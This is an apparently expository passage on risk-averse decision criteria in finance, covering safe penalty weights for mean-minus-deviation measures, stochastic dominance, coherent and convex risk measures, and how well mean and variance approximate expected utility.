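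For many other measures, a short test gives the limit on the size of the penalty. If the penalty exceeds the distance from the mean to the worst possible outcome, the gamble scores less than its own worst outcome, and the decision maker would rather receive that outcome for certain. The semideviation passes the test because no single shortfall exceeds that distance. Han, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, prove that passing the test is also enough to rule out preferring an inferior gamble. Their result covers measures that depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes, ignore added constants, scale with the size of the payoff and never penalise pooling. If the mean minus a multiple of such a measure never falls when a payoff improves in some state, it also never contradicts second-order dominance.

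The standard deviation meets these conditions but fails the test at every positive weight. For a gamble that pays a prize with probability p and nothing otherwise, the standard deviation is √((1 − p)/p) times the distance from the mean to the worst outcome, and this ratio grows without limit as p approaches zero.

### A wider range for symmetric payoffs

If all the payoffs are symmetric about their means, the limit on the semideviation doubles to 2, and the limit on the MAD becomes 1. The slope of the curve is the probability of landing below the target. For a symmetric payoff, that probability is at most 1/2 for targets up to the mean, so moving along the curve for X from μ(Y) to μ(X) adds at most half the difference in means. Hence

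L(X) ≤ S(X, μ(Y)) + (μ(X) − μ(Y))/2 ≤ L(Y) + (μ(X) − μ(Y))/2,

and doubling both sides shows that the MAD rises by no more than the mean.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show that this limit is also exact with two coin flips, one paying 4 or nothing and the other 2 or nothing. Their means are 2 and 1, and each flip's MAD equals its mean. At a weight of 1, both flips score zero. At 1.2, the first scores −0.4 and the second −0.2, so the decision maker picks the flip with the smaller prize.

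If the gambles are symmetric, weights up to 1 become safe for the standard deviation, but not for the variance. The decision maker preferred a certain zero to a free half chance of 10, and both of those are symmetric.

| Penalty on | Largest safe weight, any payoffs | Largest safe weight, symmetric payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Semideviation | 1 | 2 |
| MAD | 1/2 | 1 |
| Standard semideviation | 1 | 1.41 |
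| Standard deviation | none | 1 |
| Semivariance | none | none |
| Variance | none | none |

An investor can rely on the wider range only if the portfolios being compared have symmetric returns, and symmetric returns on each share don't guarantee this. Suppose two shares each return −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, and the second returns −1, +1 and 0 in the states where the first returns −1, 0 and +1. Together they return −2 in the first state and +1 in the other two, so their combined return is not symmetric.

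### Squaring the shortfalls

The standard semideviation, the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean, has the same limit of 1. The proof uses areas in the diagram. Half the semivariance of X is the area under its curve to the left of μ(X). If X dominates Y, the part of this area to the left of μ(Y) is no larger than the corresponding area for Y. The rest lies between the two means, under a curve that bends upwards, so it fits inside a trapezoid of width μ(X) − μ(Y) whose sides have heights L(Y) and L(X). Writing s for the standard semideviation and doubling the areas,

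s(X)² ≤ s(Y)² + (μ(X) − μ(Y)) × (L(X) + L(Y)).

A semideviation is never larger than the standard semideviation of the same payoff, so we can replace L with s on the right. Moving s(Y)² to the left and dividing both sides by s(X) + s(Y) gives s(X) − s(Y) ≤ μ(X) − μ(Y), which is the required result.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2001), in *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models*, extend the theorem to semideviations that use cubes or higher powers and then take the matching root. The limit is 1 for all of them. Higher powers also protect against more kinds of inferior choice. With the standard semideviation, for example, the guarantee covers third-order dominance, which compares the average squared shortfall below every target and can rank pairs of gambles that second-order dominance cannot.

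One such pair is a coin flip for ±21 and the earlier gamble that pays ±1,000 with probability 0.01 each. The coin flip dominates in the third order but not in the second, because its average shortfall below zero is 10.5, compared with 10 for the rare gamble. Since both means are zero, these shortfalls are also the semideviations, so a semideviation penalty of any positive weight ranks the rare gamble higher. A penalty on the standard semideviation, which is 14.8 for the coin flip and 100 for the rare gamble, ranks the coin flip higher. Keeping the weight on the semideviation in the safe range thus prevents choices that every risk-averse person would reject, but not all those that most of them would find reckless.

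### Why the result does not cover mean minus semivariance

The semivariance is the square of the standard semideviation, and both produce the same efficient set. But penalizing one at a fixed weight is not equivalent to penalizing the other at a fixed weight. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński consider a payoff with mean 0 and standard semideviation 1, and another with mean 1 and standard semideviation 2. Subtracting 0.4 times the standard semideviation from the mean gives scores of −0.4 and 0.2, so the second payoff ranks higher. Subtracting 0.4 times the semivariance instead gives −0.4 and −0.6, so the first ranks higher.

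A weight of λ on the semivariance ranks two payoffs X and Y the same way as a weight of λ(s(X) + s(Y)) on the standard semideviation. This effective weight grows with the spread of the payoffs and eventually passes 1. With a weight of 0.25 on the semivariance, the decision maker accepts a free half chance of 10, which scores 5 − 0.25 × 12.5 ≈ 1.9, but refuses a free half chance of 20, which scores 10 − 0.25 × 50 = −2.5.

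If every available payoff has a standard semideviation of at most B, the effective weight is at most 2λB, so values of λ up to 1/(2B) are safe. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński warn that such a limit may be very tight.

Measuring squared shortfalls from a fixed target avoids this problem. Porter's *Semivariance and Stochastic Dominance* (1974) showed that the efficient set for the mean and this semivariance contains only undominated portfolios, apart from ties. With a fixed target, the penalty is the same function of the outcome for every portfolio, and subtracting it from the outcome gives a risk-averse utility function. When the target is the mean, raising one outcome also raises the target, which changes the shortfalls of all the others.

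### A conditional limit for the standard deviation

The failures of the standard deviation all involve payoffs with a small chance of landing many standard deviations above the mean. Excluding such payoffs restores a safe range. Let a(X) be the distance from the mean of X to its highest possible outcome. By comparing the whole enclosed areas in the diagram, Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show that if X dominates Y, then

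σ²(X) − σ²(Y) ≤ (μ(X) − μ(Y)) × (a(X) + a(Y)).

Suppose no available payoff exceeds its mean by more than h times its standard deviation. Then a(X) + a(Y) is at most h(σ(X) + σ(Y)), and dividing by the sum of the standard deviations gives σ(X) − σ(Y) ≤ h(μ(X) − μ(Y)). A penalty that puts a weight of at most 1/h on the standard deviation therefore cannot rank the inferior gamble first.

A free prize with a 1% chance is 9.95 standard deviations above the gamble's mean, so the limit on the weight is about 0.10. The decision maker starts to refuse the gamble at exactly this limit, so it could not be set any higher for this payoff.

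For any finite list of payoffs with finitely many outcomes, the weight on standard deviation has some positive limit up to which the penalty never selects an inferior gamble. With n equally likely scenarios, no outcome can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, so a weight of 1/√(n − 1) is always safe. This weight is 0.13 for 60 months of past returns and 0.03 for 1,000 scenarios. The guaranteed range shrinks as the analyst adds scenarios, because more scenarios allow rarer prizes. The limit for the semideviation is 1 for any number of scenarios.

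The same inequality gives a limit for the variance. If neither payoff can exceed its mean by more than 1/(2λ), then a(X) + a(Y) is at most 1/λ, so a weight of λ on the variance cannot reverse the dominance. Maccheroni and colleagues found the same limit by asking when an extra dollar lowers the score. Within this limit, the mean minus λ times the variance also respects second-order dominance.

### Ties

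Even in the safe range, the theorem guarantees only that a dominating payoff scores at least as high as the one it dominates, so the two can still tie, as the ±20 and ±1,000 gambles did earlier.

Such ties occur only between payoffs with the same mean and the same semideviation. If X dominates Y and has a strictly higher mean, its score is strictly higher for every λ from 0 to 1. Some probability always lies at or above the mean, so the curve for X has a slope below 1 to the left of μ(X), and the semideviation rises by less than the mean from Y to X. A payoff with the highest score can therefore be dominated only by another payoff with the same mean and semideviation.

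The semideviation is the height of the curve at a single point. Two payoffs with equal means tie whenever their curves meet at the mean, even if one is far above the other everywhere else. Ties under the standard semideviation are much less serious, because it depends on the whole area under the curve to the left of the mean. If one payoff dominates another and they tie, their curves must coincide over that whole range. For example, a coin flip for ±10 ties with a gamble that pays −10 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 5 or 15 with equal chances. The coin flip dominates, but the two differ only in how they distribute gains.

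Ogryczak and Ruszczyński break ties by choosing the payoff with the smallest standard deviation, and for any λ above 0 and up to 1 this choice is always undominated. A payoff that strictly dominated the chosen one would have to share its score, mean and semideviation. Because the means are equal, the two payoffs' curves would have the same boundary lines, and the dominating curve would never be higher than the other and would be lower in at least one place. It would enclose a smaller area, so the dominating payoff would have a smaller standard deviation and would have won the tie-break.

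The standard deviation is safe as a tie-break because it only compares payoffs with equal means, where any dominance would not appear as a difference in means. The standard semideviation also works as a tie-break, as does the MAD with weights up to 1/2.

### Evidence from stock portfolios

Porter and Gaumnitz (1972), in *Stochastic Dominance vs. Mean-Variance Portfolio Analysis*, tested how much these failures matter for investors. According to Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, Porter and Gaumnitz formed more than 900 portfolios from securities drawn at random from the Chicago Price Relative File, then compared the mean–variance efficient set with the set that is efficient under second-order stochastic dominance. The two sets were similar, differing mainly in that the mean–variance set tended to include some portfolios with low means and low variances that the dominance rule eliminated.

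The limits on the weight explain both findings. An investor chooses a portfolio with a very low mean and variance only by putting a large weight on the variance, and large weights are unsafe. At moderate weights, penalizing variance can select an inferior gamble only when returns can land far above their mean, which they seldom do for a portfolio of many shares. With a weight of 5, as in the example from Maccheroni and colleagues, the limit is 10 percentage points above the mean. A diversified portfolio will usually stay within that over a month, but a single volatile share often won't, and a lottery ticket or a venture investment almost never will.

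## Which penalised means are coherent risk measures

Banks and regulators use risk measures to decide how much cash the holder of an uncertain position must set aside. In this sense, a risk measure ρ assigns to each payoff X the smallest amount of cash that, added to X, would make it acceptable. A negative amount means the holder could withdraw cash. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) credits Philippe Artzner and three co-authors with starting the theory of such measures.

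Suppose a decision maker accepts every payoff whose penalised mean, V(X) = μ − λD, is at least zero. Each dollar of added cash raises the mean by a dollar and leaves the spread D unchanged, so the cash required is

ρ(X) = −V(X) = λD − μ.

With a weight of 0.5 on the semideviation, the earlier payoff of 100, 60 or −40 (probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) scores 50, so the holder could withdraw $50. If the holder had paid $70 for it, the position would be worth 30, −10 or −110 and would score −20, so the holder would have to add $20.

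### The four axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. For payoffs that are gains, they are:

- Monotonicity: if X pays no more than Y in any state, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Cash: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) − c for any fixed amount c.
- Scaling: ρ(kX) = kρ(X) for any k ≥ 0.
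- Pooling: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

The axioms require that improving the payoff in any state never lowers the score V, that adding $10 in every state raises V by 10, and that doubling the payoff doubles V. The pooling axiom becomes V(X + Y) ≥ V(X) + V(Y). Without it, a firm could reduce its required cash by splitting in two on paper. Much of the literature states the axioms for losses, which reverses the signs, so a semideviation there counts losses above the mean.

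| Score | Monotonicity | Cash | Scaling | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − λ × variance | fails for every λ > 0 | holds | fails | fails |
| Mean − λ × standard deviation | fails for every λ > 0 | holds | holds | holds |
| Mean − λ × MAD | holds for λ up to 1/2 | holds | holds | holds |
| Mean − λ × semideviation | holds for λ up to 1 | holds | holds | holds |

A variance penalty fails the scaling and pooling axioms because variance grows with the square of the stake. With a weight of 0.5, a $1 coin flip scores −0.5. Two $1 bets on the same flip amount to one $2 bet, which scores −2, but scaling requires exactly −1 and pooling requires at least −1. A standard deviation penalty satisfies both axioms but fails monotonicity, because at every positive weight some free prize scores below zero.

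The semideviation satisfies the pooling axiom because the shortfall of a sum is never larger than the sum of the separate shortfalls. If X lands 10 below its mean and Y lands 4 above its mean, their sum is 6 below its mean. If both land below their means, their shortfalls add.

Ararat and colleagues prove that the MAD of the sum of two payoffs equals the sum of their MADs unless the payoffs sometimes land on opposite sides of their means. Suppose that in four equally likely states X pays −3, −1, 1 and 3, while Y pays −1, −3, 3 and 1. Each has a MAD of 2, and their sum, which pays −4, −4, 4 and 4, has a MAD of 4. The standard deviation of the sum is also 4, but the separate standard deviations add up to 4.47. The MAD therefore does not reflect this diversification, though it still satisfies subadditivity, which allows the risk of the sum to equal the sum of the risks.

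### Why a deviation alone is not a risk measure

The MAD and the semideviation fail two of the axioms when used without the mean. Adding $1,000 to every outcome should reduce the required cash by $1,000, but it leaves both measures unchanged. They also fail monotonicity. A coin flip that pays 10 or 20 has a MAD of 5, and a certain zero has a MAD of 0, so the coin flip is riskier under the MAD even though it pays more in both states.

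Rockafellar, Uryasev and Zabarankin (2006) call both the mean absolute deviation and the semideviation deviation measures in *Generalized deviations in risk analysis*. A deviation measure does not change when a constant is added to the payoff, is positive for every uncertain payoff, and grows in proportion to the payoff. Its value for a sum of payoffs is never larger than the sum of its values for each payoff. The standard deviation is also a deviation measure, but the variance is not, because doubling a payoff quadruples its variance.

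### Coherence for semideviation weights up to 1

The mean minus λ times a deviation measure satisfies the cash, scaling and pooling axioms for every weight λ ≥ 0, so only the monotonicity axiom limits how large λ can be.

Write L for the semideviation. Suppose Y pays at least as much as X in every state, and let Z = Y − X be the improvement, which is never negative. Pooling gives

V(Y) = V(X + Z) ≥ V(X) + V(Z),

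so it is enough to show that V(Z) is not negative. Since Z never falls below zero, it can never be more than E[Z] below its mean. Its average shortfall L(Z) is therefore at most E[Z], and

V(Z) = E[Z] − λL(Z) ≥ (1 − λ)E[Z] ≥ 0

for any λ from 0 to 1.

The dominance theorem already implied monotonicity in this range, because an improvement in every state is a special case of dominance. The proof here needs only a weaker condition: for any deviation measure, the mean minus the penalty is monotone as long as every payoff with no possible losses scores at least zero.

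### Testing the MAD at weight one

The MAD is twice the semideviation, so its limit is 1/2. A free ticket that pays h with probability q and otherwise nothing shows that the limit cannot be higher. Its MAD is 2q(1 − q)h, and its score is

qh × (1 − 2λ(1 − q)),

which is negative whenever q is below 1 − 1/(2λ). At a weight of 0.6, the decision maker refuses free tickets with less than a one-in-six chance of winning. At a weight of 1, the decision maker refuses every free ticket with less than an even chance. A 10% chance of $100 then scores 10 − 18 = −8, so the holder would have to set aside $8 against a ticket that cannot lose money.

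Ararat and colleagues nevertheless say that the mean and the MAD, combined at weight one, form a coherent risk measure. Their argument relies on the claim that no outcome is further from the mean than the worst outcome, which is true of outcomes below the mean but not always of those above it. The ticket's worst outcome is 10 below its mean, and its prize is 90 above. Its MAD of 18 exceeds the 10 that their condition allows, but its semideviation of 9 does not. The error does not affect the portfolios in their paper, because their method of building them only needs the MAD to be a deviation measure.

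### Every strictly cautious coherent measure is a penalised mean

The condition that the MAD breaks at weight one is part of a general result. Rockafellar and colleagues match deviation measures with coherent risk measures through the pair of formulas

ρ(X) = D(X) − μ and D(X) = ρ(X) + μ.

Deviation measures and coherent risk measures correspond one-to-one if each meets a condition. The deviation measure must never exceed the distance from the mean to the worst outcome, a property called lower range dominance. The risk measure must satisfy ρ(X) > −μ for every uncertain payoff, so that the penalised mean, −ρ(X), is below the mean μ.

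If D satisfies lower range dominance, a payoff that is never negative has a deviation of at most its mean. Its score is therefore at least zero, and monotonicity follows by the proof above. Conversely, a coherent score is never below the payoff's worst outcome, so the matching deviation satisfies lower range dominance.

Some scores defined in other ways can therefore also be written as penalised means. One is the lower-tail average, the mean of the worst fraction κ of outcomes, also known as expected shortfall or conditional value-at-risk. In the three-outcome example, the worst half consists of −40 with probability 0.2 and 60 with probability 0.3, so its average is 20. This equals the mean of 60 minus a deviation of 40. The most cautious coherent score is the worst outcome, −40, and its deviation is 100, the largest that lower range dominance allows.

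The mean on its own is coherent but falls outside the match because its penalty is zero. Ang, Sun and Yao (2018) discuss another exception in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*. Their measure divides the states into groups, finds the worst outcome in each, and averages these outcomes using the groups' probabilities. If the groups are wet and dry years with equal chances, a crop that pays 100 in every dry year and nothing in a wet one scores 50. This is its mean, so its uncertainty carries no penalty.

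Such a measure depends on which states an outcome occurs in. Ang and colleagues cite a theorem by Föllmer and Schied that, for bounded payoffs, any coherent measure that depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes is either the mean itself, which implies indifference to risk, or the mean minus a deviation measure. The four axioms do not determine which deviation measure to subtract, so they give no reason to prefer the semideviation to, say, a lower-tail average.

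### The semideviation as caution about probabilities

The penalised mean with a semideviation can also be written as an ordinary mean under altered probabilities. Let p be the probability that the payoff falls below its mean. The semideviation counts μ − X in those cases only, so it equals

L = pμ − E[X; X < μ],

where the last term adds up the outcomes below the mean, each multiplied by its probability. Subtracting λL from μ gives

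V(X) = (1 − λp)μ + λE[X; X < μ].

Each outcome at or above the mean appears only in the first term, so its probability is multiplied by 1 − λp. An outcome below the mean appears in both terms, so its multiplier is 1 − λp + λ, or 1 + λ(1 − p). The new probabilities still add up to 1, because

p(1 + λ(1 − p)) + (1 − p)(1 − λp) = 1.

In the example, only −40 is below the mean, so p = 0.2. At λ = 0.5 the multipliers are 1.4 and 0.9.

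| Outcome | Original probability | Multiplier | New probability | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 45 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 16.2 |
| −40 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.28 | −11.2 |

The contributions add up to 50, the same as 60 − 0.5 × 20.

These are also the most pessimistic probabilities within a fixed set. The set contains all the probabilities obtained by multiplying each outcome's original probability by a multiplier, provided that the new probabilities add up to 1 and the largest and smallest multipliers differ by at most λ. The most pessimistic choice gives the highest allowed multiplier to every outcome below the mean and the lowest to every outcome above it.

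Ang and colleagues state the general theorem that, under a mild continuity condition, a risk measure is coherent exactly when its score is the lowest expected payoff over some fixed set of probability distributions. They note that a version for finitely many states existed long before the term "coherent". Such a score satisfies the axioms because each expected value does so separately, and the lowest expected value of X + Y cannot be below the sum of the lowest values for X and for Y, since the same distribution must be used for both.

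The multipliers also explain why the weight λ is limited to 1. For λ up to 1, 1 − λp cannot be negative. Above 1, it becomes negative when p is large enough, and a larger prize then lowers the score. A weight of 1 on the MAD is equivalent to a weight of 2 on the semideviation. For the free ticket with a 10% chance of $100, p is 0.9, so the multiplier for winning is 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8. The prize therefore has a "probability" of −0.08 and contributes −8 to the score.

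According to *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (Burgh and Melo, 2026), this kind of risk aversion can be read as aversion to uncertainty about the probabilities. Someone who trusts the probabilities and dislikes shortfalls makes the same choices as someone who cares only about the average but distrusts the probabilities, so we can't tell from choices between gambles which description is right.

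Burgh and Melo study a planner who allocates college places or job training. Here the outcomes belong to different people, and the multipliers give extra weight to those who are worse off. Coherent criteria shifted places towards people with lower welfare in data on college attendance, but did not change the allocation in data from a job training programme.

The semideviation gives weak protection against wrong probabilities. It multiplies each outcome's probability by at most 1 + λ, so no probability more than doubles within the coherent range, where λ is at most 1. If an analyst estimates the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100, the semideviation penalty raises the estimate to at most 1 in 500.

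### The semideviation as a lower-tail average

The same score can be built from the mean and a lower-tail average. Write T(κ) for the mean of the worst fraction κ of outcomes. For λ from 0 to 1,

V(X) = the minimum over κ from 0 to 1 of (1 − λκ)μ + λκT(κ).

*Statistical inference and hypotheses testing of risk averse stochastic programs* (2016) gives this formula for losses. It works because the expression equals μ − λκ(μ − T(κ)), where κ(μ − T(κ)) is the sum of the distances below the mean over the worst fraction κ of outcomes. This sum grows as κ takes in more outcomes below the mean and shrinks once κ starts to take in outcomes above it. It is therefore largest when κ is the probability of falling below the mean. At that point the sum equals the semideviation, and the whole expression reaches its minimum.

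An outcome exactly at the mean adds nothing, so any κ from the probability of landing below the mean to the probability of landing at or below it gives the minimum. In the example, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5.

| κ | Lower-tail average | Mixture at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −40 | 55 |
| 0.2 | −40 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 56 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |

The formula is an example of a Kusuoka representation, which expresses a coherent measure through mixtures of lower-tail averages. Given some technical conditions, every coherent measure that depends only on the probabilities of outcomes has such a representation. A measure can have more than one, and *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (2012) identifies the smallest one for the semideviation.

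This form shows how the semideviation differs from the lower-tail averages that banks use. A bank typically fixes κ at a few per cent and looks only at extreme losses. With a semideviation penalty, κ depends on the payoff and is about one half for a roughly symmetric one, so the criterion mostly measures ordinary shortfalls below the mean. The worst half of the ±20 coin flip averages −20, which gives a semideviation of 0.5 × 20 = 10. The worst 1% of the gamble that pays ±1,000 with probability 0.01 each averages −1,000, which gives 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The second gamble's losses are 50 times as large but 50 times less likely, so the two gambles tie at every penalty weight. A criterion based on the worst 1% alone would score them at −20 and −1,000.

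### Semideviations with higher powers

The semideviation of order r raises each shortfall to the power r, takes the average and then the matching root:

(E[max(μ − X, 0)^r])^(1/r).

Order 1 is the semideviation and order 2 is the standard semideviation. *Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information* (2025) states that subtracting λ times any of these semideviations from the mean gives a coherent measure for λ from 0 to 1. The earlier proof carries over. These measures satisfy the pooling axiom by Minkowski's inequality. If a payoff is never negative, no shortfall exceeds the mean, so the semideviation of any order doesn't exceed it either.

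Ang and colleagues show that 1 is the exact limit for order 2, using a payoff with two outcomes. In terms of the free ticket with winning probability q, the score at order r is

qh × (1 − λ(1 − q)^(1/r)).

For any λ above 1, this is negative when q is small enough. Higher orders lead to the mistake over a wider range of q. With λ = 1.25, the decision maker refuses free tickets with winning chances below 20% at order 1, 36% at order 2 and 49% at order 3.

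Within the coherent range, a higher order emphasises the worst outcomes more. The table uses a weight of 0.5 for the three-outcome example.

| Order | Semideviation of that order | Score | New probability of −40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 44.7 | 37.6 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 30.8 | 0.43 |
| Limit as the order grows | 100 | 10 | 0.60 |

At order 2, Ang and colleagues define the set of allowed probabilities by measuring how far each multiplier lies above the lowest one and requiring the root mean square of these distances to be at most λ. A rare outcome contributes little to the mean square, so its multiplier can be large. For the ±1,000 gamble and a weight of 0.5, the multiplier on the loss is 5.95, which raises its probability from 1% to almost 6%. At order 1 the multiplier is 1.495. Someone who wants a coherent measure and worries about underestimated disasters therefore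 has a reason to prefer the standard semideviation, although it makes the score more sensitive to the assumed size of the disaster.

### Objections to the axioms

Economists have questioned the pooling axiom. In *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, Rau-Bredow (2019) argues that bank mergers can create extra risk, including higher payouts by deposit insurers. Suppose one bank owes its depositors 100 and has assets of 100, while another owes its bondholders 100 and has assets of 20. If the banks merge and all creditors rank equally, assets of 120 must cover debts of 200. Depositors recover 60, and the insurer, which owed nothing before, pays 40.

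The combined shortfall is 80 with or without the merger, but the merger changes who bears it. The axiom concerns a decision maker who holds both payoffs and receives their sum, and the deposit insurer is not in that position. The example is a good reason not to infer from the axiom that mergers are safe for everyone, but a weaker reason for an investor to reject the axiom when ranking portfolios.

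The scaling axiom is harder to defend. With a weight of 0.5 on the semideviation, a coin flip that wins $140 or loses $60 scores 40 − 25 = 15, so the decision maker accepts it. Under this axiom, the same person must also accept a flip that wins $1.4 million or loses $600,000, even if the loss means bankruptcy. An investor who can borrow without limit at a fixed rate faces a similar problem. If a risky asset scores above zero after borrowing costs, every increase in the holding raises the score. Otherwise, the best holding is zero.

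The scaling property does little harm when the total stake is fixed, as when an investor divides a given sum among shares, and it makes the ranking independent of the currency. But Burgh and Melo acknowledge that it may be too restrictive in some settings, and they extend their main results to measures without it.

These wider measures are called convex risk measures. They keep monotonicity and the cash axiom but replace scaling and pooling with a weaker requirement, that a blend of two payoffs must score at least as high as the same blend of their scores. The mean minus a multiple of the variance meets this requirement but fails monotonicity, so it is not a convex risk measure. Han, Wang and Wu keep a deviation measure but apply a non-linear function to it.

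A standard convex measure is the entropic one, whose score is

−(1/γ) ln E[exp(−γX)],

where γ > 0 sets the degree of caution. The table compares it, at γ = 0.001 per dollar, with the semideviation at a weight of 0.5.

| Coin flip | Semideviation score | Altered probability of losing | Entropic score | Altered probability of losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$140 or −$60 | 15 | 0.625 | 35 | 0.55 |
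| +$1,400 or −$600 | 150 | 0.625 | −34 | 0.88 |
| +$14,000 or −$6,000 | 1,500 | 0.625 | −5,307 | nearly 1 |

The entropic score also has a worst-case form. It is the lowest possible sum of the expected payoff under altered probabilities and a penalty for departing from the original ones. When the stake is ten times larger, a given shift in the probabilities lowers the expected payoff by ten times as much, but the penalty is the same. The worst case therefore puts more probability on losses as the stake grows. A coherent measure uses the same set of allowed probabilities at every stake, so the altered chance of losing stays at 0.625.

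Dropping the scaling axiom lets a decision maker accept small gambles and refuse large copies of them. With γ = 0.001, the decision maker refuses this type of coin flip once the possible loss exceeds about $540. That limit is the same for someone with savings of $1,000 and someone with $1 million, because the cash axiom still applies and money already in hand cannot change the ranking of gambles. Making caution depend on the stake relative to wealth requires dropping the cash axiom too. As Burgh and Melo point out, the usual utility functions with constant relative risk aversion violate this axiom, so they produce neither coherent nor convex measures.

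## How well mean and spread stand in for expected utility

Under expected utility, a decision maker assigns each outcome x a utility u(x) and ranks random payoffs X by their average utility, E[u(X)]. The function u rises with x if the person prefers more money to less, and it is concave if the person avoids risk, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount whose utility equals the gamble's expected utility. With u(x) = √x, a coin flip between 0 and 100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Since √25 = 5, its certainty equivalent is 25, although its mean is 50.

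John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule of maximising expected utility in 1944 from axioms about consistent choice. Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, explains that his case for variance rests on this rule. He recommends choosing by mean and variance because the result comes close to maximising expected utility, even when nobody knows the investor's utility function. He put this argument at the back of his 1959 book because he feared that money managers would otherwise not read the book.

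### When mean and spread are enough

One way to make two numbers sufficient is to restrict the utility function. If u(x) = x − bx² with b > 0, then

E[u(X)] = μ − b(μ² + σ²),

so the mean and variance determine the expected utility of every payoff. But this function peaks at x = 1/(2b), and beyond that point more money is worse. The investment researcher Mark Kritzman writes, in a 2014 review of Markowitz's book *Risk-Return Analysis*, "I have never met anyone with such a preference."

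No risk-averse utility function u makes expected utility depend only on the mean and the MAD. Replacing an outcome below the mean with a gamble that has the same average and stays below the mean changes neither number. If the two numbers determined expected utility, the replacement would never change it either, so u would have to be a straight line below the mean and, by the same argument, above it. This would have to hold wherever the mean lies, so u would be a single straight line, which implies indifference to risk.

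The economist Karl Borch argued in 1969 that preferences over mean and variance are illogical. *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) revisits his claim that nobody can draw indifference curves for them. Borch considered any two combinations of mean and standard deviation that an investor rates as equal, where the one with the higher mean also has the higher standard deviation. He could construct two gambles with those values that share one outcome and differ only in the other. The gamble with the higher mean then pays more in one case and the same in the other, so no sensible person would be indifferent between them. For the MAD, this construction works only if the penalty weight exceeds 1/2, meaning that the investor demands more than half a dollar of extra mean per dollar of extra MAD.

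The alternative is to restrict the payoffs. Suppose every available payoff has the form

X = μ + sZ,

where Z is a random quantity with mean zero and the same distribution for all of them, and s ≥ 0 stretches it. Expected utility then depends only on μ and s. It rises with μ, and for a concave u it falls as s grows. The average of u(μ + sZ) is a concave function of s, and it is highest at s = 0, because a risk-averse person never prefers a gamble to its mean.

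In a location-scale family, such as the normal distributions, the standard deviation, the MAD and the semideviation are fixed multiples of the scale parameter s. They therefore rank payoffs of equal mean identically, and every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser agrees with that ranking. For normal payoffs, a weight of 1 on the semideviation penalises risk as much as a weight of about 0.4 on the standard deviation.

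Combining assets in a portfolio can change the shape of the return distribution, even if each asset's return has the same shape. Two independent uniform returns, for example, add up to a triangular one. Elliptical distributions are joint distributions, such as the multivariate normal and the multivariate Student t, for which every weighted sum of the returns has the same shape. When returns are elliptical, all the measures share one efficient set. Tail measures share it too. For example, MOSEK's *Other risk measures*, a guide to optimisation software, notes that for normal returns the distance from the mean to the lower-tail average is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is 2.06 for the worst 5% of outcomes.

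The equivalence fails when returns are skewed, though some skewed families of distributions are still manageable. *Efficient frontiers for portfolios under SSD and law-invariant risk measures* (Sayit, 2022) derives explicit frontier portfolios for normal mean–variance mixtures, in which a random factor changes both the volatility and the average return. The result holds for any convex risk measure that depends only on the probability distribution of outcomes, including the semideviation penalty at weights up to 1.

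### Why variance approximates a smooth utility function

For other payoffs and utility functions, the case for variance is an approximation. Near the mean, a smooth utility function is close to a parabola:

u(x) ≈ u(μ) + u′(μ)(x − μ) + ½u″(μ)(x − μ)².

Taking the average removes the middle term, because deviations from the mean average zero, and leaves

E[u(X)] ≈ u(μ) + ½u″(μ)σ².

The second derivative u″ is negative for a risk-averse person, so variance lowers the score. For an investor with logarithmic utility, the formula becomes ln(1 + μ) − σ²/(2(1 + μ)²), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the return R. Both gambles below have a mean return of 10%.

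| Return, equal chances | Exact expected log | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| +30% or −10% | 0.0785 | 0.0788 |
| +100% or −80% | −0.458 | −0.239 |

The approximation is excellent for the first gamble but poor for the second, because a parabola fitted at the mean doesn't follow the logarithm's steep fall as losses approach 100%.

The MAD has no such derivation. The absolute value |x − μ| has a corner at the mean, so it cannot appear in the expansion of a smooth utility function. The difference matters most for small gambles. Someone with wealth of 100 and logarithmic utility would give up 0.50 to avoid a coin flip for ±10, but only 0.005 to avoid one for ±1, which is one-hundredth as much for one-tenth of the stake. A weight of 0.05 on the MAD gives the correct 0.50 for the larger flip but 0.05 for the smaller one, ten times too much.

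Squaring the MAD would make the penalty shrink at the right rate, but the correct multiple depends on the shape of the payoff distribution. The variance equals the squared MAD for a fair coin flip, but is 1.57 times as large for a normal payoff and twice as large for a Laplace payoff.

### How good the approximation is for investors

Haim Levy and Markowitz tested the variance formula in 1979. They treated historical returns as if they were the true distributions, calculated the average utility of each, and compared it with an approximation based on the mean and variance. Their data included annual returns on 149 investment companies and both annual and monthly returns on 97 individual shares. Markowitz reports these correlations between exact and approximate expected utility:

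| Utility function | Returns | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + R) | Investment companies, annual | 0.997 |
| ln(1 + R) | Individual shares, annual | 0.880 |
| ln(1 + R) | Individual shares, monthly | 0.995 |
| ln(1 + R) | Random portfolios of 5 or 6 shares, annual | 0.998 |
| −exp(−3(1 + R)) | Investment companies, annual | 0.949 |
| −exp(−5(1 + R)) | Investment companies, annual | 0.855 |
| −exp(−10(1 + R)) | Investment companies, annual | 0.447 |

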